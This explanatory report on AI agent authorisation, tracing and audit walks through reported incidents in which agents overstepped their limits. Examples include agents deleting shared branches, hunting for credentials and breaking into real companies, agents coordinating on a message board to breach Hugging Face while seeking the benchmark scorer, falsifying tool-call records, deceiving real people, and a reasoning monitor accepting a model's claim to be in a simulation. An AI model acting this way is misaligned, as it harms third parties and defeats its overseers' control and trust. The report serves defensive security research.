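The first row shows the main limit of both tests. Without the inbox, the assistant passes both but can still send Birch's price to Acme, because the tests only address attackers. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that meeting it is not enough to make an agent safe. The third row would suit this company best because the assistant could still do most of the work, but it relies on a clerk reading every draft carefully.

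The Rule of Two has a further gap even against attackers. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that the original diagram of Meta's rule marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent that reads strangers' messages (A) and can change things (C) may do harm without access to private data. Willison added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

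Both tests are still useful for a first look at a set of tools, partly because they take a minute to apply. A failure reveals a specific danger to deal with. Passing rules out only one route to theft, so the company still has to consider what the agent might do by itself.

### Is this only a badly written policy?

A sceptic could say this is nothing special, because the company had a rule about prices and nobody turned it into a check. If somebody had written "no letter to a supplier may draw on another supplier's prices" and given the harness the labels to enforce it, the harness would have blocked the letter.

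This is right about many cases. Pandey and colleagues divide what a user authorises into five parts: the agent stays within the task, discloses only what the purpose allows, does not misuse untrusted sources, keeps to what people have consented to share, and checks that delegated authority is still valid before using it. A monitor that records enough can check four of these within a single run, but not the kind of purpose violation in the calendar example.

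An experiment of theirs supports the sceptic directly. They gave a small model, Qwen3-30B, a calendar task with a limit on how much it could disclose in total. It went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs, though each action was permitted. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose hardly helped, leaving 20 failures. A guard that kept a running total prevented all of them and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. Once somebody had written the right rule, the problem disappeared. (A second model, Gemma 4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.)

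The objection is weaker where nobody could have written the rule in advance. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of a tool that sends money. Using it is correct if the user asked the agent to refund somebody, but theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed policy for a general-purpose agent has to permit the tool in both cases or forbid it in both. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) likewise concludes that rules in general turn out too strict in some contexts and too loose in others, because their writers can't foresee every context.

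OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a case similar to the Acme task. An agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. The payment rules may allow both the supplier and the amount, but a renewal is a new contract, and the company asked the agent only to process invoices. Adding a rule about subscriptions would fix this case, but the next case would probably involve something other than a subscription.

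The same problem arises with the letter accepting Acme's price increase, which would be proper if the clerk had asked the assistant to settle terms. A policy that refers only to the tool, the credential and the text would treat the letter the same way whether or not the clerk had asked for that.

Policies can be made to depend on the task. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) has developers predict the intents behind requests, write rules for each one and add a fallback for requests that match none. *Sapien* and *Contextual Agent Security* instead generate a policy from each request and have software enforce it. The sceptic could fairly count both as better-written policies, but the first covers only intents that somebody predicted, and the second needs a model to work out what a short request permits. Pandey and colleagues also acknowledge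 that specifying a purpose for a realistic workflow can take substantial human judgement.

Anthropic's classifier shows how hard that judgement can be. It follows a strict principle, "The prompt establishes what is authorized", and treats anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which does not obviously include overwriting the change's history. The classifier had the user's exact words and a rule against overwriting history, but it still couldn't reliably determine whether the user had agreed.

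## What do records of tool calls and handoffs reveal?

Suppose the letter to Acme has gone out with Birch's price in it. The company can find out how the price got there only if the harness kept a record of the run.

A trace is the record of one agent run and consists of spans. Each span describes a single operation, such as a tool call, and has an identifier, start and end times, and often the operation's input and output. Every span except the first also has the identifier of its parent, the span in which it took place, so the spans form a tree.

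In this version of the Acme run, the assistant looks up the invoice and then gives the letter to a subagent that can send email. The ledger entry contains the finance department's note about Birch's price, and the assistant copies the note into the subagent's task. Without the calls to the model, the trace looks like this:

```
a1  invoke_agent assistant           09:00:00 to 09:00:41
├── b2  execute_tool search_inbox    09:00:03 to 09:00:04
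├── c3  execute_tool query_ledger    09:00:09 to 09:00:10
└── d4  invoke_agent letter_writer   09:00:15 to 09:00:36
    └── e5  execute_tool send_email  09:00:33 to 09:00:35
```

Both agents were running when the email went out, so the times alone couldn't show which one sent it. The parent of `e5` is `d4`, so the letter writer sent it. The times would help even less if the assistant had started several subagents at once.

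### What the software records by default

OpenAI's Agents SDK keeps traces by default. OpenAI's *Tracing module*, part of the kit's reference documentation, lists the fields for each type of span:

| Type of span | Fields |
|---|---|
| Agent run | Agent's name, its tools, the agents it can hand over to, type of output |
| Model call | Input, output, model, settings, tokens used |
| Tool call | Tool's name, input, output, any MCP data |
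| Handoff | Names of the two agents |
| Guardrail | Guardrail's name, whether it triggered |
| Request for an MCP server's tool list | Server, tools it returned |

The list of tools in an agent's span shows what the agent could have done as well as what it did. An administrator who read `d4` would find `send_email` in the list and might ask why a letter-writing agent needs it.

The handoff entry names the two agents but omits the text that passed between them, so a reader has to compare the model calls before and after the handoff to check whether a restriction was passed on. A guardrail's entry has no field for why the guardrail triggered.

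The tree can also make the transfer of a conversation from one agent to another look like delegation to a subagent, even though the first agent has given up control. According to OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, the new agent's span has the first agent's span as its parent. This keeps the trace connected.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for such records, so that one company's monitoring software can read records from another company's agent. The span names in the Acme trace follow its conventions for generative AI. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agent runs, with fields for the agent's name, version and conversation. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers tool calls. It recommends recording the tool's name but makes the arguments and result opt-in.

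With those defaults, the company would learn that the letter writer called `send_email` at 09:00:33, but not what the letter said. OpenAI's SDK normally keeps the inputs and outputs of tool calls, so it could record much more of the same run. OpenTelemetry also makes the full list of tool definitions opt-in, because the list can be long. A trace may therefore include a description of the tool the model chose, but not of the other tools available to it.

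These conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not made an official release there by 21 August. A company that searches its traces by field name should record which version of the conventions its software uses, because a later version may rename the fields.

### Following a call into another system

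The ledger may run on a server that belongs to another team and keeps its own traces. To join the two sets of records, both sides need the same trace identifier. The July 2026 revision of MCP reserves three fields for this, called `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, which travel with the request. Leaving out some required fields, the ledger query could look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
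  "params": {
    "name": "query_ledger",
    "arguments": {"supplier": "Acme", "invoice": "4417"},
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The `traceparent` value contains the format version, the trace identifier, the calling span's identifier, and a set of flags. The ledger's server can open its own span under the same trace and record the caller's span as its parent. If it then contacts the payments service, it can pass on the trace identifier. According to the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, monitoring software can then show the path from the user's application to the last service as one tree.

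Some developer kits already worked this way. The revision standardized the field names because a kit that used a different name, such as `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, would have broken the link, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change.

A shared identifier is more useful now that MCP has no sessions. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) points out that no single component now observes the whole interaction. MCP's maintainers are also phasing out its logging feature and recommend OpenTelemetry for structured records.

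The trace fields are optional, and they don't prove who sent a request. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns developers not to base security decisions on the names that clients and servers report for themselves, since the protocol does not verify them. Developers should treat trace identifiers with the same caution, because a sender can copy or invent one. Every service that receives the request, including services outside the company, can also read any labels a developer puts in `baggage`, such as the clerk's name.

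### Reading the boundary crossings

Names and times in the Acme trace are not enough to answer questions about permission. The table adds the columns an investigator would want, assuming the harness uses delegated tokens.

| Span | Acting agent | Principal | Credential | Security domain | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a1` Run the assistant | Assistant | Clerk | Clerk's login | The company's agent software | The clerk's request |
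| `b2` Search the inbox | Assistant | Clerk | Delegated token for the inbox | Shared inbox | Acme's emails |
| `c3` Query the ledger | Assistant | Clerk | Delegated token for the ledger | Company ledger | Finance staff, whose note includes Birch's price |
| `d4` Run the letter writer | Letter writer | Clerk | None | The company's agent software | The assistant's task, with the note from `c3` |
| `e5` Send the letter | Letter writer | Clerk | Delegated token for outgoing mail | Acme's mail system | The letter writer's text, based on `d4` |

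An investigator can find the boundary crossings by sorting the tool calls by time and noting where the domain changes. It changes between `b2` and `c3`, when the assistant goes from the inbox to the ledger, and again between `c3` and `e5`, when the letter reaches Acme. The credential also changes at both points.

The clerk's request required both crossings, so neither is a fault in itself. The last column shows what went wrong at the second crossing. Birch's price entered the run at `c3`, passed to the letter writer at `d4` and left the company at `e5`.

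The table also shows that the credential used to send the letter doesn't identify the agent that sent it. The letter writer uses the assistant's existing connection to the mail system, and that connection's token identifies only the clerk and the assistant. The mail system's log would therefore attribute the letter to the assistant, and only the trace shows that the letter writer sent it.

In practice, much of this table would be missing. OpenAI's span types have no dedicated fields for a principal, a credential or a security domain, and OpenTelemetry's fields for tool calls don't include them either. OpenTelemetry has a field that identifies a data source, but it belongs to agent runs and retrievals rather than tool calls. It would also identify the shared inbox, not Acme as the author of an email.

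The credential is the most serious omission because it is the hardest to reconstruct. An investigator can often infer the domain from the tool's name and find the principal if the application recorded who started the conversation. But the same ledger query could run under the clerk's token or a service account with much wider permissions, and the rest of the span would look identical. Developers can add the missing information because OpenAI's SDK accepts free-form metadata on traces and custom spans. They should record an identifier for the token, not the token itself.

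### Finding the step that caused a failure

A long run can produce far more than five spans, and researchers have tried to automate the search for the faulty one. Three projects from 2025 provided the basis for this work.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts failures found in traces from several multi-agent systems into 14 types. Its taxonomy, MAST, groups these types into faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. A reader who looks only at the final answer could miss some mistakes in the first two groups. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) cites Cemri and colleagues for failure rates of up to 86.7%.

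In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could trace failures to their source. Their Who&When dataset contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the responsible agent and the step with the decisive error in each log. The models' best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and only 14.2% for identifying the step. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes two ways to set up this task. The model either receives the whole log at once or reads it step by step and stops at the step it identifies as the error.

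The two scores can differ this much because one agent usually takes many steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a prediction can name the right agent and still pick the wrong step. If an assistant made forty calls, knowing that it caused the failure does little to help a company repair its system.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande et al., 2025) is a benchmark of 148 traces in which people marked the errors. A model has to find and classify all of the errors, including those that did not decide the outcome. The best model in the original test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

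These results come from 2025 models, and later methods have improved on some of them. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scores each step for signs of error without having a language model write an analysis. On Who&When, it located the faulty step more accurately than the LLM-based methods and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. It also uses a step's position in the log, so some of its advantage may depend on where errors tend to fall in that dataset. *DCFA* (2026) reports that methods relying on a model's own reasoning get worse on long traces, where people most need help.

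The newest work makes more use of handoffs. *CoLFA* (November 2026) combines handoff records with matches between the content of different steps, because a mistake may show up in a different step from the one that caused it. In the Acme run, the price shows up in the letter, but the assistant had already put it in the letter writer's task.

Researchers do not even agree on what the decisive step is. *DCFA* defines it as the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. By that definition, the assistant made the decisive error at `d4`, since the letter writer would not have known Birch's price if the assistant had left it out. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead looks for the point at which failure became inevitable:

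*t*\* = the earliest step *t* after which every possible continuation fails.

At `d4`, the letter writer could still have left the price out of the letter. Failure became inevitable only at `e5`, when the letter writer sent the letter. Different agents are therefore at fault for the same disclosure under the two definitions. *Who Broke the System?* notes that human annotators often disagree as well, so a low score may partly reflect uncertainty about the right answer.

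A larger limitation of these studies is that they can miss permission violations in runs that complete the task. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, for example, examines runs that end with an incorrect final answer. If the letter to Acme got the invoice paid at a lower price, a benchmark that checked only whether the agent completed the task would count the run as a success. Finding the disclosure requires a record of both the company's rule and the run.

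### Consent, motives and missing steps

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) points out that ordinary security logs record events such as a file change or a network connection, but not what the user wanted. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can export logs of the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network proxy's decisions to allow or deny connections. When a security alert reports unusual activity by Codex, another agent compares the alert with these logs and sends its analysis to OpenAI's security team.

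The prompt and the approval are evidence of consent, but they don't prove it. The clerk may have approved the letter without reading it. If Codex's automatic review is on, a subagent can approve some requests, so an approval in the log may not have come from a person. It would help to record who or what approved each action and the exact text the approver was shown.

It is also hard to establish why the letter writer included the price. A model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to what it is doing, and the spans might look the same whether the cause was excess initiative, a mistake or a prompt injection. If the trace contains the emails, an investigator can at least search them for requests for information about other suppliers.

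Some actions leave no span. Wang points out that agent operations appear in a trace only if the surrounding software is set up to report them, and that a gateway can record only the traffic that passes through it. A single span for a command-line tool may also cover a script that opens fifty files and contacts two servers, without recording each of those actions. The operating system's logs might show them, so an investigator needs those logs too.

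A trace may also end where the company's own systems end. If the assistant sends the letter to the translation firm's agent, the company can record only its request and the reply. The firm could supply its own spans under the same trace identifier, but a record is "exactly as trustworthy as the party who kept it" (Siddique), and the company couldn't check whether the spans were complete or accurate.

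Siddique proposes a partial remedy, cMCP, an open-source gateway that checks each tool call against a written policy. It can run in a Trusted Execution Environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or change. The processor signs a statement of which code and policy are running, and the gateway produces a signed record of the calls, so an outside organisation can check the record without trusting the operator.

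The software is still a developer preview, and the signed record covers only the gateway. It can show which tools an agent called and the policy decisions on those calls, but not what happened inside the tool's server or whether the policy was good. An outsider could confirm that the company's gateway had allowed the letter to Acme under an approved policy, even if that policy had no rule about prices. Siddique also acknowledges an attack that extracts signing keys from some of these processors with equipment costing less than $1,000, though it requires physical access to the machine.

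### How much to record

A trace that includes every prompt and tool result can help people investigate permission problems, but it also contains copies of parts of the inbox and the ledger. Anyone who can open the trace can read Birch's price, even if the finance department wouldn't let them into the ledger.

This is one reason OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default. It also cites storage costs and regulation. Developers who need the content can put it directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for settings such as pre-release testing. For production systems with sensitive data or a large volume of records, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference on the span.

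Storing call records separately from returned data would suit the Acme assistant, because administrators could see which agent called which tool while the finance department controlled access to what the ledger returned. The agent, principal, credential identifier and domain take up little space, so saving storage is a poor reason to leave them out. These fields can still be personal data, because they show what a named clerk was doing and when.

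Operators can also save money by keeping only a sample of traces. A sample is usually enough to measure how fast a system runs, but it may omit the one run that disclosed a price. OpenTelemetry's guidance partly addresses this: if a developer has set up separate storage for content, the software should send content there whether or not the sample includes the span.

Many organisations do not yet have records this complete. Illumio, a security company, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers across 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). In October, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 84% of respondents claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

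Even 49% may be too high, since respondents were assessing their own organisations and may not have checked whether their traces identify the credential behind each call. Another October survey, by Salt Security, found that only 12.5% fully track their agents' actions, according to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026). The companies behind both surveys sell security products, and differences in their questions and samples could explain much of the gap.

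## When have agents gone beyond what they were authorised to do?

The best-documented cases of overreach come from organisations that kept records of their agents' runs and later read them closely. The most serious happened in cybersecurity tests in 2026, but agents have also overreached in routine programming work.

### Vague requests in ordinary work

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one case, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a codebase) from a shared server. Another agent uploaded an engineer's access token for GitHub, a code-hosting site, to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to run migrations, which usually change a database's structure, on a live production database. Anthropic attributes all three to excess initiative, one of four causes of dangerous actions it identifies.

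The table adds two further examples that Anthropic adapted from the log.

| What the agent did | What the user had asked | What the agent assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Issued a command to delete branches on the shared server | "Clean up old branches" | The request covered the shared copies as well as those on the user's machine |
| Tried to delete a job on the cluster | "Cancel my job" | The job with the most similar name belonged to the user |
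| Looked for other credentials after a login error | A task that needed a login | Any credential it found was available for this task |
| Uploaded the engineer's token | Not stated | It could copy a token that it was able to read |
| Tried migrations on the production database | Not stated | The task covered the live database |

Anthropic's post doesn't state the requests in the last two rows, so the assumptions there are guesses based on what the agents did.

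An agent that runs with an engineer's access can usually delete whatever the engineer can, so the controls would not be expected to stop the command to delete the branches. The problem there was the difference between what the user typed and what the user may have meant. The search for credentials was different because another credential could have let the agent cross a permission boundary that the login error had just enforced.

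The log doesn't show how often this happens. Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions to test its classifier, all from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it searched, and the collection can't include actions that nobody noticed.

### How often agents overreach without an attacker

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether agents exceed their authorised scope. Its requests contain no attack, and the agent can complete every task without leaving that scope. The benchmark also requires logs to cover every route by which the agent could act out of scope, because it would otherwise count unlogged violations as good behaviour.

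The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios, whose developers ran four coding agents on six models about 7,500 times. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI took unrequested actions substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks the user before it continues.

Claude Code overreached in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when the developers removed that statement. The survey suggests that the agent responds to a familiar kind of sentence rather than working out the limits from the task. That may be too harsh, since a statement of scope is information about what the user has agreed to, and a good assistant should act on it. But users rarely list what is off limits, so 17.1% is probably closer to the rate they would see on tasks like these.

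*SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of benign tasks, across 10,000 runs with four coding agents and five models. In one example, a routine data migration, all four agent and model pairs shown leaked production credentials. *SNARE* generates its scenarios to elicit this behaviour, so the rate would probably be lower in a random sample of programming work. According to the paper, ordinary coding benchmarks count such runs as successes.

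### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what new models can do, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models 122 times in total, and the unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

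In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 overreached in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised actions came from that one run. These percentages are less reliable because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and an agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent deceived real people while trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. A maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but noted that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

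The agents reached the internet without escaping from their sandbox, because AISI had given them access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. It had not specifically told the agents to leave real people alone, because it thought models with alignment training would not need that instruction. The agents therefore had permission to reach almost anything online, but authority only to solve the challenge on the simulated network.

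In a number of runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. Faulty prompts explain only part of the behaviour, since in some runs the agent went beyond that scope even though it had the instructions it needed.

The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation, which could have caught the behaviour sooner.

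AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Willison (2026) found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and disabled filters. That is a fair view of the choice of targets, but the deception is harder to explain by the set-up, because nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone.

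### From OpenAI's test environment to Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. About 95% of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

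OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) makes it possible to follow the agents from one security domain to the next.

| Security domain | What OpenAI had agreed to | What the agents did | Date in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation environment | Each agent works alone on its own task | Looked for other ways to pass | From 7 |
| Shared internal service | Installing software packages | Exchanged messages, then circumvented restrictions | From 8 |
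| Internet | No access | Searched for material about their tasks | From 8 |
| A customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform | No access | Took control of the application and used it as a base | From 9 |
| Hugging Face | No access | Ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories | 11 to 13 |

Agents also targeted OpenAI's own systems and had gained administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

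Unlike in the AISI case, OpenAI's controls forbade most of these steps, and the agents got around them. The early messages are an exception. In May, agents in training had already begun leaving each other notes on the shared service, using only the access OpenAI had given them for installing packages. Their permissions allowed this, but OpenAI had never agreed to that use.

OpenAI had several earlier signals:

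- On 8 May, an agent in training received a task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to get to the internet and failed.
- On 12 May, another agent left the first note asking other agents for help.
- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
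- On 4 July, heavy activity by agents made the shared service unavailable. The next day, investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), available information did not reach the leaders handling the July outage. They did not know about the message board or realise how much the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response.

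Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's own monitoring flagged unusual activity on its internal systems. OpenAI connected this activity to the intrusion on 20 July and announced the link on 21 July.

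Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used a language model to sort security alerts, and that related alerts revealed the intrusion. Analysis agents then reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task the company says usually takes days. Fortune (2026) reported a later count of 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told the magazine that the agent had only simulated its destructive cloud commands. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

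### Impossible tasks and persuasive peers

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that the agents driving the incident had used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort. They rarely gave up, and some tried riskier approaches as they worked longer.

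The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the benchmark's scorer. They had already found a way to work out the flags, but after reading the benchmark's paper they concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version never made that check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

OpenAI gave outside researchers access to many of the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

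OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so those 700 were only a few percent of the total. But 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly took part. The other agents' influence probably explains some of this difference, but the agents that found the board were mostly those with impossible tasks that were already looking for ways to cheat. Nobody ran similar agents without the board for comparison.

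The agents' written reasoning gives more direct evidence that they influenced one another. One agent noted that its task did not cover Hugging Face and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent's reasoning continued: "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" The second agent had no authority over Hugging Face, so it could not authorise the first to act there. A different agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

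Some agents declined to take part. OpenAI quotes two that refused to join, describing the activity on the board as unethical or as hacking. Other agents held back from particular steps. One found that it could email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent, but another agent vetoed the idea. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely limited what agents did. They searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

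Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators warn that this analysis probably contains errors and may be too charitable to the attackers. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents being studied had falsified the record of at least one tool call. The falsifications the investigators found were all small tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the accounts of why particular agents acted as they did.

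### Claude models on real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports three incidents across six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems.

The agents had to retrieve a hidden flag from a fictional target. Their prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the agents with access to the internet. The prompt also set no limits on where the agents could look for the flag.

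The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it continued.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. It had reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.
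- An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found all three on 24 July, the day after it began its review. By the time of the report, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that the models had believed the prompt. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) largely changed its mind. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

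The new view rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model at a chosen point in a transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when they strengthened the evidence that the environment was real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it had seemed, because the model continued in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

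This evidence is better than the models' own statements about what they believed, which Anthropic admits it had relied on too heavily. It is still hard to tell whether a model held a belief by mistake or because it was convenient. The assessment also added a fourth incident that the first review had missed, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026. Anthropic then ran an automated search of about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

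### Four points of comparison

| | Anthropic's log | AISI | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Ordinary programming work | Hard, and seemingly impossible in some runs because of faulty prompts | Very hard, and often impossible | Hard, with targets that some agents could not reach |
| Permissions granted | Enough to change shared systems | Open internet, on purpose | No internet, but access to a shared service | Open internet, by mistake |
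| Influence of other agents | None reported | Later agents reused what earlier ones had left | Strong, through a message board | None |
| Detection | An employee refused the action, or somebody noticed later | General network monitoring, after three days | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI's monitoring | A review months after the earliest incident |

Task difficulty is the most plausible common factor in the tests. An agent that can't succeed within its scope has more reason to look outside it, and the 93% figure fits this well. But the everyday cases show that an agent can also overreach on an easy task when the request is vague.

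In AISI's and Anthropic's tests, the agents used access they already had, so closing the network connection would probably have prevented the harm. OpenAI had closed the connection in its test, but its agents got through anyway. Restricting access is still worthwhile, but OpenAI's test shows that a restriction can be weaker than its operator thinks.

The Hugging Face attack grew much larger because agents shared discoveries and divided up the work. But a single agent can seriously overreach on its own, as happened in each of Anthropic's incidents.

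Detection came late in all three test cases, partly because nobody was watching the runs closely as they happened. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but had not applied it to these evaluations. It estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate has the benefit of hindsight, and this kind of monitoring can miss attacks. According to Anthropic's assessment, one of its newer monitors, which also reads a model's reasoning, would not have flagged Mythos 5's attack because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

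The software around the model also makes a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that using the harness and system prompt from the production version of ChatGPT can reduce this propensity by a factor of more than 100. This is strong evidence that results from a stripped-down test don't carry over directly to a product. However, the factor alone doesn't show how often the model would still compromise infrastructure. A 100-fold reduction could be from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%, which over a million tasks would leave about 5,000 compromises or about 100.

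### Why the tests don't give a rate for everyday use

The percentages from these incidents vary widely, and each mainly reflects which runs the researchers counted. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's first review found them in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%, but many of those runs may never have given the agent a chance to overreach. Anthropic later recreated one of the scenarios, designing it so that the only solution lay outside the stated scope. In that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

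None of these samples resembles ordinary work. The agents had instructions to break into something, so the main question was whether they attacked the right computer. The testers had removed safeguards that customers' agents normally have. Some of the models were research versions that the public can't use, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to conduct a cyberattack. That seems reasonable for attacks on strangers' systems, although Anthropic has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

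We can't conclude that the rate at which agents exceed their authorisation in everyday use is close to zero. The agents in Anthropic's log were doing normal work for its staff when they tried to delete things that might have belonged to someone else. Everyday agents also often hold real credentials for systems their users care about, so even a small misjudgement can do damage.

The benchmarks for overeager behaviour come closer to everyday use because their tasks are ordinary, but their scenarios aren't a random sample of what people ask for. Measuring how often agents exceed their authorisation would require a random sample of everyday runs with complete traces, and a way to find out what each user had agreed to. What the user agreed to is harder to establish, as in the case of the old branches, where only the user could say which ones they meant.

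## What can rules enforced outside the model prevent?

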